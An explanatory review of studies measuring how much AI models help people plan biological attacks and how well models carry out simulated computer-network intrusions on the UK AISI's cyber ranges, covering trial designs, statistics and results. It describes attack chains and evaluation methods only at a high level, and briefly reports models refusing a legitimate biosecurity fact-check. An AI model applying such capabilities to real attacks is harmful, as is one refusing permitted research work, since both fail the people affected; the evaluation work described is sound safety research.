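|---|---|---|
| Version of GPT-4 | Research version | Standard version |
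| Conversations with a refusal or technical error | about 1% | about 10% |
| Gain in accuracy with GPT-4 | 0.88 points | 0.25 points |
| Gain in completeness with GPT-4 | 0.82 points | 0.41 points |

None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it had made, since making many comparisons raises the odds of finding an effect by chance. OpenAI noted that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, with no correction. The study had about 25 people in each condition, so it could detect only very large effects. OpenAI summarized the results by saying that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

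The experts gained more than the students, but that doesn't show that expertise makes a model more useful, because the two groups used different versions of the model. The gain in completeness may also come partly from style, because a model writes down every detail it produces, whereas someone searching the web may find a detail and not record it.

OpenAI treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a sign of increased concern. More people reached it with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again the differences weren't significant. The company admitted that nobody knew how large an increase would be dangerous. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models are so old, but later trials have also had small groups and difficulty deciding what a score means.

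### Novices with several models

By 2025 the models were much better at biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used eight benchmarks to test 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those assigned to use AI could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compare the answers.

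AI companies now commonly use one of the benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* explains that each question describes a laboratory situation, often with an image, and the test-taker must say what went wrong or what to do next. The questions are meant to cover practical knowledge that is hard to find through a web search. In the version that Zhang and colleagues used, participants had to pick every correct statement from a list of four to ten. Random guessing on a list of five would be right about 3% of the time.

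Novices with only the internet scored 5.1% on the VCT, novices with models scored 27.7%, and experts working without AI scored 22.2%. The novices with models also scored higher than the experts on a test about human pathogens (41.3% to 31.0%), but lower on one about molecular biology (25.3% to 32.5%). They scored higher on three of the four benchmarks for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the two groups may not have worked under the same time limits.

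Across all the tasks, Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy itself was about 5% in the control group and a little over 17% among novices with models, roughly three and a half times as high. That is a large gain, but the novices with models still got more than four in five answers wrong.

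The written tests also depended on very few people, since ten participants without a scientific background answered most of the questions. These ten switched between the two conditions from one task to the next. The other 47 participants had scientific training and programming experience, and most did a single coding task each. Some people in both groups had tested language models before, so they may have been better at using them than a typical beginner.

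Models made no clear difference on one benchmark, a long exercise in virology. The control group scored 58.2% and the group with models 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed the main advantage of having a model, finding the right source. If so, much of the uplift on other benchmarks may have come from help finding sources. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

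Models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the novices' score. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the model scored 60.5% and the novices 42.2%. The comparison is a little unfair to the novices, since Zhang and colleagues could pick the best model after seeing the scores, while the novices had to choose without knowing them. On the human pathogen test, the novices scored almost the same as the average model.

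Still, a person who copied out a good model's answers would have outscored most participants on several of these tests. About 83% of the novices with models tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Checking is normally sensible, but a beginner who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one may reject the right one. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

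The users therefore limited the measured uplift. They could have got more help from the same models by asking better questions or trusting the answers more often. But copying a model's answers works well on an exam because somebody else has already chosen the questions. A person planning an attack would have to work out which questions mattered, and nobody would mark the answers. Confidence would be a poor guide, since novices who used models and said they were 100% sure were right only about 45% of the time.

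The one clear exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people add something on less structured problems. They may be right, but a few participants had found questions from the exam online, which may explain part of the higher score.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the novices with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards, and they conclude that safeguards hardly reduce misuse. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because Brown and colleagues found that models rarely refuse exam questions that only border on misuse. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, however, Turner (2026) reports that nearly every model he tried refused at some point when he asked AI agents to check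 the facts in his review of biosecurity research. Refusal rates seem to depend heavily on how a task looks, and a legitimate review can look more suspicious than an exam question.

### Trained biologists writing protocols

Anthropic has run written trials for several generations of Claude. In an early trial, groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had basic internet resources and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for the other six developers it assessed, though OpenAI had published its GPT-4 study the year before.

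The later trials used people with doctorates in biology but no background in weapons or defence. Anthropic describes the trials in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the document that reports its tests of the model. Participants had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders scored each protocol on a 96-point scale and checked it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

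| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Mean critical failures (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a control group of six who had only the internet. But none of the protocols written with Mythos Preview was complete, and all but two had at least four critical errors. The best had two critical errors, the same as the best protocol written with Opus 4.6. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical errors would be notable.

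The groups are too small to rank the models with much confidence. Users of Opus 4.6 made one more critical error on average than users of the older Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 group also had four days to use its 16 hours, while the others had three. The improvement of 1.3 errors from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview is less impressive given the unexplained difference of one error between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

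Mythos Preview did about as well alone as it did with a biologist. The model's own mistakes seem to have limited its performance, and having a doctorate was not enough for a biologist to correct them. In Zhang and colleagues' study, by contrast, the novices held the models back.

In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to devise a catastrophic scenario. Outside experts judged that no plan had both benefited greatly from the model and been likely to succeed. They also noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without pointing out its flaws. Anthropic separately asked more than a dozen specialists to probe the model. Their median rating for uplift was 2 out of 4, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Several specialists thought it helped most in areas the user knew little about, although one cautioned that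 people have trouble spotting errors outside their own field.

Anthropic called its judgment about novel weapons "much less clear" for the later Claude Mythos 5 than before, and thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, agrees with Anthropic that this model probably can't replace the rare expertise needed for a novel weapon. But it objects that the evidence relies on subjective grading by possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons. The reviewers also wanted an outside organisation to check the biological and chemical findings, as one had for other kinds of risk.

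### The distance between a score and a risk

Turner's review is mainly about what biosecurity tests measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. For example, Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on the VCT, where experts averaged 22.1%, but the protocols that biologists wrote with the model contained 4.3 critical failures on average. A VCT question presents a specific problem and a list of possible answers, while someone writing a protocol has to notice the problem themselves and get every other step right.

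An average score can also improve a great deal before anyone succeeds. Suppose, as a simplification, that each of the 18 critical failures is equally likely and independent of the others. The chance of avoiding all of them is then:

(1 − mean failures / 18)^18

If errors were independent, a protocol would have about a 0.03% chance of containing no failures when the average is 6.6, a 0.7% chance when the average is 4.3, and a 15% chance when it is 1.8. Real errors are not independent, so these figures are not estimates of what Claude's users could do. But the pattern is a reason to be careful with a finding that no plan would have worked, because the number of working plans can stay at zero through several generations of models and then rise quickly.

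Someone with a flawless written protocol would still have to carry it out, and Anthropic warns that the procedure in its trial is difficult even for experts. OpenAI's researchers were surprised by how much dangerous information was already online in 2024. Because bioterrorism has remained rare, they suspected that lack of laboratory access and expertise was a more likely obstacle than lack of information. If they were right, a model that improves people's plans may add little to the number of successful attacks.

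There have been too few biological attacks for researchers to compare plans' scores with outcomes and learn, for example, how often a plan that scored 7 out of 9 succeeds. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 attacks with biological weapons among the 209,706 in the Global Terrorism Database, which covers about fifty years, and the median death toll of those 36 was zero.

### Why researchers still test on paper

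Defenders of written tests can reply that planning is a real step in an attack. If an attacker needs both a workable plan and the ability to carry it out, the chance of success is the chance of having such a plan multiplied by the chance of then carrying it out. Suppose a model raises the chance of a workable plan from 1% to 10%, and 2% of people with such a plan could carry it out. The chance of success is still small, but it rises tenfold, from 0.02% to 0.2%. A laboratory study that gave every participant a good protocol would not measure this increase.

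Written tests are also much quicker than laboratory work. The median participant in OpenAI's study finished in about three hours. Anthropic could give the same task to users of three successive models and compare the results, subject to the caveats above. A developer can run the VCT on a new model without recruiting anybody. Speed matters to companies that want to act before an attack. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI rejects waiting for a biological threat event before deciding on safeguards.

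Written trials are also safer because no one handles a pathogen, though participants may still learn dangerous information. OpenAI screened its volunteers for criminal records and kept the study small partly because every repetition would expose more people to the material.

The defence of written tests is most convincing when participants do badly. If trained biologists with plenty of time and a model without safeguards can't write a workable protocol, beginners with the same model probably can't either. A good score is harder to interpret, because the person might still fail in the laboratory. A bad score is reassuring only if the participants had access to the model's full abilities, which most of RAND's teams did not.

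Written tests can no longer be used this way once models outscore experts, because a high score doesn't rule anything out. Anthropic has already dropped evaluations on which Opus 4.5 had reached the ceiling. It can write harder ones, but they would still not show whether people can do the work by hand, which a 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices set out to measure.

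## The 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025. It gave people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to learn the main skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. About half of them could use the leading AI models of the time, and the rest had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest public randomised trial of its kind. Very few people in either group completed the core tasks, and the group with AI models did no better than the group without them. Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, reports that this surprised many experts who had expected more uplift.

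### How the trial worked

Active Site advertised for participants around Boston, at universities, on social media and at community events. Applicants had to be adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the techniques tested. Of the 153 participants, 81% were undergraduates. Half came from the biological sciences, about a third from other technical subjects, and the rest from the humanities or other fields. They weren't typical members of the public. The 127 who took a nonverbal reasoning test at the end of the trial averaged about 115, on a scale where the average is 100.

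All participants first had four hours of training in using LLMs. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Active Site paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study.

The internet group could use search engines, YouTube, textbooks and scientific papers. They could read discussion forums but not post on them, and nobody in either group could email or message other people for help. Active Site blocked AI tools on the internet group's devices and network, including the AI summaries in search results. Four people in that group later admitted to occasionally using AI for the study, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions. The other group could switch freely between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google,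 such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when the companies released them in August.

These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen conversations for dangerous content. The trial therefore estimated how much the models helped people who already had access to them (p1 − p0 in the formula for added harm). It did not test whether anyone could get past the safeguards.

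Participants attempted five tasks, starting with a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus in cells. The remaining task was measuring an amount of RNA. Hong and colleagues kept the materials in the different tasks unrelated and low-risk, so that nobody could combine the results into something dangerous. The virus cannot reproduce by itself and is generally simpler to make than influenza.

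Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find a suitable method, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them, because two coordinators collected the samples under code names and mixed those of both groups together. Before the trial began, Active Site publicly registered its main outcome, which was whether a person completed all three core tasks. This prevented it from picking the most striking result afterwards.

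The researchers later changed some details. They lowered the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original amount, because participants had received too little material to reach the original amount. They also replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. They made both changes before they learned who was in which group, so they could not have used them to favour one side.

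The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI companies, helped fund the trial. Hong and colleagues state that the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

### Results

Only nine of the 153 novices completed all three core tasks, 4 of the 77 with models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio in the table, U, is the success rate with models divided by the rate without.

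| | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

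The group with models had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a p-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without, a significant difference (p = 0.025). People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average.

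Hong and colleagues conclude that access to models did improve performance in cell culture. They may be right, but the evidence is a little weaker than that wording suggests. They tested four tasks without correcting for the number of tests. The simplest correction would multiply the p-value of 0.025 by four, giving 0.10, which is not significant. Leaving out people who missed sessions also makes the groups less random, although similar numbers dropped out of each (13 with models and 12 without).

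The apparent benefit in virus production may have come partly from more participants with models succeeding at cell culture, which they had to do before they could try to make a virus. 53 people with models succeeded at it, compared with 42 without. Of those, 14 people with models (26%) and 9 without (21%) went on to produce enough virus. The ratio between these rates is 1.23, compared with 1.54 for the full groups.

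The clearest sign of a benefit was in partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the group with AI models had a higher completion rate on every step except the last one of molecular cloning. This count overstates the evidence, because anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has usually completed the first four. A statistical model that used only the furthest step each person reached gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. The researchers had also registered a halfway milestone for each of these tasks in advance. More people with AI models reached it in three tasks, and the groups were practically equal in virus production, but again no difference was significant.

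How much partial progress matters depends on how long an attacker can keep working. Someone who gets halfway in eight weeks has not made a virus, but might finish with a year to work.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

Active Site had planned for many more successes. It assumed that 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of people with them would complete the core tasks, and experts surveyed for a companion study had predicted 12% and 27%. At Active Site's assumed rates, a trial with about 75 people in each group would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But so few people succeeded that chance could change the result. If two more people with models had succeeded, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

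A rough calculation shows how large an effect the trial could have detected. The test was one-sided, meaning that it looked only for a benefit from the models, and it used the 5% significance level. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 20% with 76 people in each group, the difference has to be at least:

1.64 × √(2 × 0.133 × 0.867 / 76) + 0.84 × √((0.066 × 0.934 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 76) ≈ 0.136

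The values 1.64 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the 80% chance of detection, respectively, and 0.133 is the average of the two success rates. The required difference is about 13.6 percentage points, close to the assumed rise of 13.4. The trial could therefore reliably detect an increase from 6.6% only if the success rate reached about 20%, roughly a tripling.

Hong and colleagues' own calculation is similarly discouraging. If models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%. The trial would therefore probably have missed an AI model that nearly doubled the number of novices who could do this work, an effect that would be important for biosecurity.

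The trial is more informative about very large effects. The upper limit of the confidence interval for the risk ratio is 2.62, so models from mid-2025 are unlikely to have increased these participants' success rate fivefold, the effect size Vaccaro and colleagues used as their example.

To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This means that, if the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value is in that range. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. The estimate for completing the whole core sequence was slightly lower, at 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

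These estimates use more of the data, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people succeeded. The analysis also assumes that the five tasks are similar enough for results on one to inform estimates for the others. If AI made people much better at cell culture but no better at cloning, an average would misstate its effect on both. Overall, the trial suggests a modest benefit, but the results are also consistent with no benefit or with a success rate more than twice as high.

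### The dispute over manual skill

Biologists often attribute failures like these to a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain from practice and find hard to put into words. The newsletter The Connected Ideas Project read the trial this way, stressing that biology depends on technique and timing as well as text. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) likewise lists limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for non-experts who use AI. Participants' opinions fit this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn some techniques better from a demonstration than from text.

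Other results fit it less well. More than half of the people without models succeeded at cell culture, although biologists usually learn such work from a mentor. Molecular cloning had a much lower success rate, and it starts with a problem that can be solved at a computer, which is choosing the right pieces of DNA from a collection. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong answers to such questions. People with models requested their first materials sooner than the others but were no quicker to request the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

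In November 2026, researchers from RAND and SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the Virology Capabilities Test, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the cloning task. They used chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out where the novices with access to models had gone wrong.

In the original data, 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials, 56 of those requested the right ones, and 12 completed the task. Rodriguez and colleagues noticed that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and had then used the wrong ones. The original counts had therefore made it look as though nearly everyone who started had a workable plan and most of them then failed at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues recounted according to what each person did in their final attempt.

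| | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| People with models | 77 | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right pieces of DNA | 56 (requested) | 33 (used) |
| Also used the right method | not counted | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Apparent success rate at the bench | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |

The recount greatly changes the estimated benefit of better advice. If all 60 people who requested materials had followed a correct plan and 21% of them had succeeded at the bench, about 13 would have completed the task, only one more than actually did. If 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed it, or 32% of the whole group, compared with 18% of the people without models.

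The 41% figure is probably too high for that purpose, and Rodriguez and colleagues present it as an upper estimate. People who chose the right plan may also have been more careful at the bench, so the others might have failed even with good advice. Counting only final attempts could also exaggerate the effect, because someone who used the right pieces at first, failed through clumsiness and then switched to the wrong ones would count as a planning failure.

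The recount also doesn't prove that the models caused every wrong choice, since a participant could have misunderstood or ignored correct advice. Wrong choices could explain the lack of uplift only if people with models chose no better than people without them. Both groups requested the right materials at a similar speed, which suggests this was the case, but the reanalysis showed that a correct request is a poor guide to what someone went on to use.

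Still, the recount seriously weakens the claim that manual skill was the main barrier in this task. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had the wrong pieces or the wrong method in their last attempt, so it would have failed however skilled they were. The other 17 failed despite having a workable plan. Both knowledge and manual skill seem to have held people back, and an AI company can improve a model's knowledge much faster than a novice can develop manual skill.

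Rodriguez and colleagues also compared the mid-2025 models with models from 2026. They found that the newer models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and handled badly written questions much better. They expect that future trials could find greater uplift. This seems likely for choosing DNA, because the problem is purely computational. However, the comparison tested only the quality of the advice, and researchers would still have to measure how many novices could carry it out.

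### The pilot at Los Alamos

The only other wet-laboratory experiment in this section is much smaller. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet laboratory. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. They had about three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein.

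Three of the five people with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five in the internet group, who had no AI. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper gives the total for the internet group as three of five, but its description of the two attempts accounts for only two successes. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, so the final figures don't show what novices could achieve without that help.

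The Los Alamos pilot is more useful for its lessons about design. Its task proved too easy, and the researchers recommend using one that hardly anyone can complete without AI. In Active Site's trial, the core tasks were so hard that hardly anyone completed them with or without AI, which left too few successes to compare. An ideal task is one that people rarely complete without a model but often complete with one. Researchers can't easily identify such a task before they know how much the model helps.

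The pilot's researchers also suggest letting every participant attempt each stage, even if they failed the previous one. Active Site did this only in part, since people who failed at cell culture never got to try virus production. Their more radical proposal is to give up on statistical significance and record in detail how people use the AI and where they fail. The reanalysis of the cloning task shows how valuable such records can be. But a detailed record of ten people cannot establish the size of an effect, and a company needs at least a rough idea of that size when deciding whether to release a model.

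### Whether novices are the right people to test

The more likely attackers may be people with scientific training, whom a trial of novices does not test. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995 and had also tried to make biological weapons, had members with advanced scientific training. US investigators concluded that a government biodefence researcher sent the 2001 anthrax letters. A trained biologist might need help with only one or two difficult steps, and would be better than a novice at asking precise questions and spotting wrong answers. If so, models will become dangerous when used by experts before they become dangerous when used by novices, and a developer that waits for novices to succeed in a trial will notice the danger too late.

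The main reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If there are a thousand novices for every trained biologist, and the same small share of each group attempts an attack, then adding 0.01 percentage points to a novice's chance of success produces as many extra attacks as adding 10 points to a biologist's. No trial of practical size could detect such a small gain for novices. The two groups may differ in how often they want to attack, and an expert's attack might do more damage. Still, because there are so many novices, a threat from them would be a new kind of problem. The need for training has until now excluded most people from this sort of violence.

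Both concerns are reasonable and call for separate trials. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that uplift may depend on what a person already knows, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps. Hong and colleagues found no sign that previous experience in biology changed how much the models helped with cell culture, but their participants all had so little experience that the finding provides almost no evidence about experts.

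Trained biologists have taken part in written trials, such as Anthropic's, but there appears to be no public trial of how much AI helps them in the lab. One difficulty is that experts' existing skills vary enormously. To account for this, each expert could do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. Researchers would then compare each person's two results, so the study would need fewer people.

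### Whether the participants used the models well

Some participants may have got little from the models because they didn't know how to use them. The most active user generated 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models process, while others generated almost none. Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a struggling cell culture or an unfamiliar machine might have got them better advice. The true share may be lower, because the researchers could not count images uploaded to Claude. A determined attacker would have more training than the four hours participants received, and could practise for months.

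Heavier use of the models didn't clearly lead to better results. Hong and colleagues estimated that a person whose use was one standard deviation higher had 1.39 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture, but the confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, which includes both a considerable benefit and some harm. The researchers also didn't randomly assign how much each person used the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions.

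Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models came to think that the models had helped them less, while participants without models became more convinced that one would have helped. Because the two groups reported similar frustration and effort, Hong and colleagues suggest that the first group's disappointment came from the models' shortcomings and not only from the difficulty of the work.

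Researchers who want to predict what ordinary novices would do shouldn't train participants to use the models better, because poor use is part of what they are trying to predict. Participants need much more practice if the purpose is to find the most that a model could contribute. Hong and colleagues accept that their trial may underestimate what more proficient novices could achieve, and they warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. Better models may also make skilled use matter less, if Rodriguez and colleagues are right that the latest ones cope better with poor questions.

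Other differences from a real attempt made the participants' work easier. They had a prepared laboratory and materials, worked on separate tasks instead of one continuous project, and did a simplified version of molecular cloning. But they had only 156 hours, could not study at home and could not ask another person for advice. Both groups worked under these conditions, so it is unclear whether the conditions made the difference between the groups larger or smaller. A model might, for example, be especially useful for setting up a laboratory, which the trial left out.

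### Whether the result still applies

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. GPT-5 was available for only about the last two weeks of the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days. The trial therefore does not measure what a novice could do with a model from late 2026, and its modest estimate of uplift is no reason to feel reassured about such a model.

Newer models also have weaknesses that matter in a laboratory. In *LabBench*, which is separate from the older LAB-Bench question set, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects and asked them to decide what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria, which the researchers based on the laboratory's actual decisions. The study is a company's own preprint and covers drug discovery and genomics, where the right decision may be less clear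 than in a standard procedure. A novice following a well-known method might rarely need such judgment until something went wrong.

Settling the matter would require another trial with current models and more people, or with tasks that more people can finish. Active Site has said it is committed to repeating and refining its method. No results from a newer wet-laboratory trial appear to be public yet.

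## Simulated attacks on computer networks

Active Site's volunteers had to work with a harmless virus because they could not be allowed to make a dangerous one. Researchers who study computer attacks can run much more realistic tests. They can build a cyber range, a simulated network isolated from real systems, and let an attacker attempt every stage of an attack, from initial reconnaissance to data theft.

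An AI model can carry out every step of a simulated network attack itself, because none of the steps are physical. A program can then check whether the model reached its goal, for example by looking for a piece of data that only a successful attacker could have. This avoids most of the problems with judges in jailbreak tests, because an attack that doesn't work gets no credit, however convincing it sounds.

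Researchers began with smaller tests called capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which a person or model exploits a weakness to find hidden data, the flag. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) moved on to building its own cyber ranges because CTF challenges were too simple and unrealistic and poorly represented the monitoring that real defenders do, according to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025). Models have also become very good at CTF challenges. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the institute's expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

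### The Last Ones

In AISI's range The Last Ones, the attacker has to steal sensitive data from a protected database inside a simulated company. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack as a chain of 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. Steps are actions such as surveying the network, stealing login details or using them to reach another machine. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours for the whole chain. This estimate doesn't show how many experts would finish or how much their times would vary.

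Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also finished 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial equipment and that no model had completed before.

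Ten attempts are too few to rank models precisely. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45%, the average of their results, the newer one would still come out at least three successes ahead by chance about 13% of the time. The newer version's success at Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. Failures can also be hard to interpret. The earlier version got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary office network, so its failure revealed little about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

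The average number of steps also needs care. A score of 22 out of 32 sounds like two-thirds of an attack, but an attacker who stops there hasn't stolen the database. As with the critical failures in Anthropic's virology protocols, small gains in reliability can make a large difference to the final result. Suppose that every step has the same chance of success, s, and that one failure ends the attack. The chance of finishing is then:

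s^32

If the attacker has a 96.3% chance of completing each step, it finishes about 30% of the time. If the chance is 98.4%, it finishes about 60% of the time. Models on a range can retry a failed step, so these figures aren't estimates of their actual reliability.

Results also depend on how much computing the testers allow. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. McFadyen and colleagues argue that many evaluations stop too early, so a low score may only mean that the model ran out of budget. They recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets. Such a range is informative about both well-resourced attackers and those with less to spend.

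AISI uses a low limit of 2.5 million tokens on its shorter tasks so that it can compare models over time. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of task that models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than this trend. However, only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so AISI can no longer use these tasks to find the limit of what such models can do.

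### What finishing a range shows

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody had given it access. It didn't claim more because The Last Ones had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real networks often have. The test also didn't penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms, although in a real company the first alert might have ended the attack.

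AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a fictional research company with separate networks for corporate work, administration and research, and with automated protection on its computers. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no route planted by its designers, so a model had to find weaknesses that AISI might not know about. The goal was to gain administrative control of the research network.

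Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. AISI published these results on December 1, 2026:

| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
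| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve runs about one time in twenty, but the change from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be due to chance.

Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether they could have got in from outside. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' security features because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. The network was small, had no real users and did not use the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

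The most important omission was again active defenders. Zero Energy had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to signs of an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra usually needed more than 15 hours, which would give an alert security team plenty of time to cut it off. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC saying the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable team.

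Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Many organisations have nobody watching their networks at night, so the lack of defenders on the range is fairly realistic for them. AISI regards the results as a minimum because it thinks larger budgets, better supporting software or a person steering the model could improve them.

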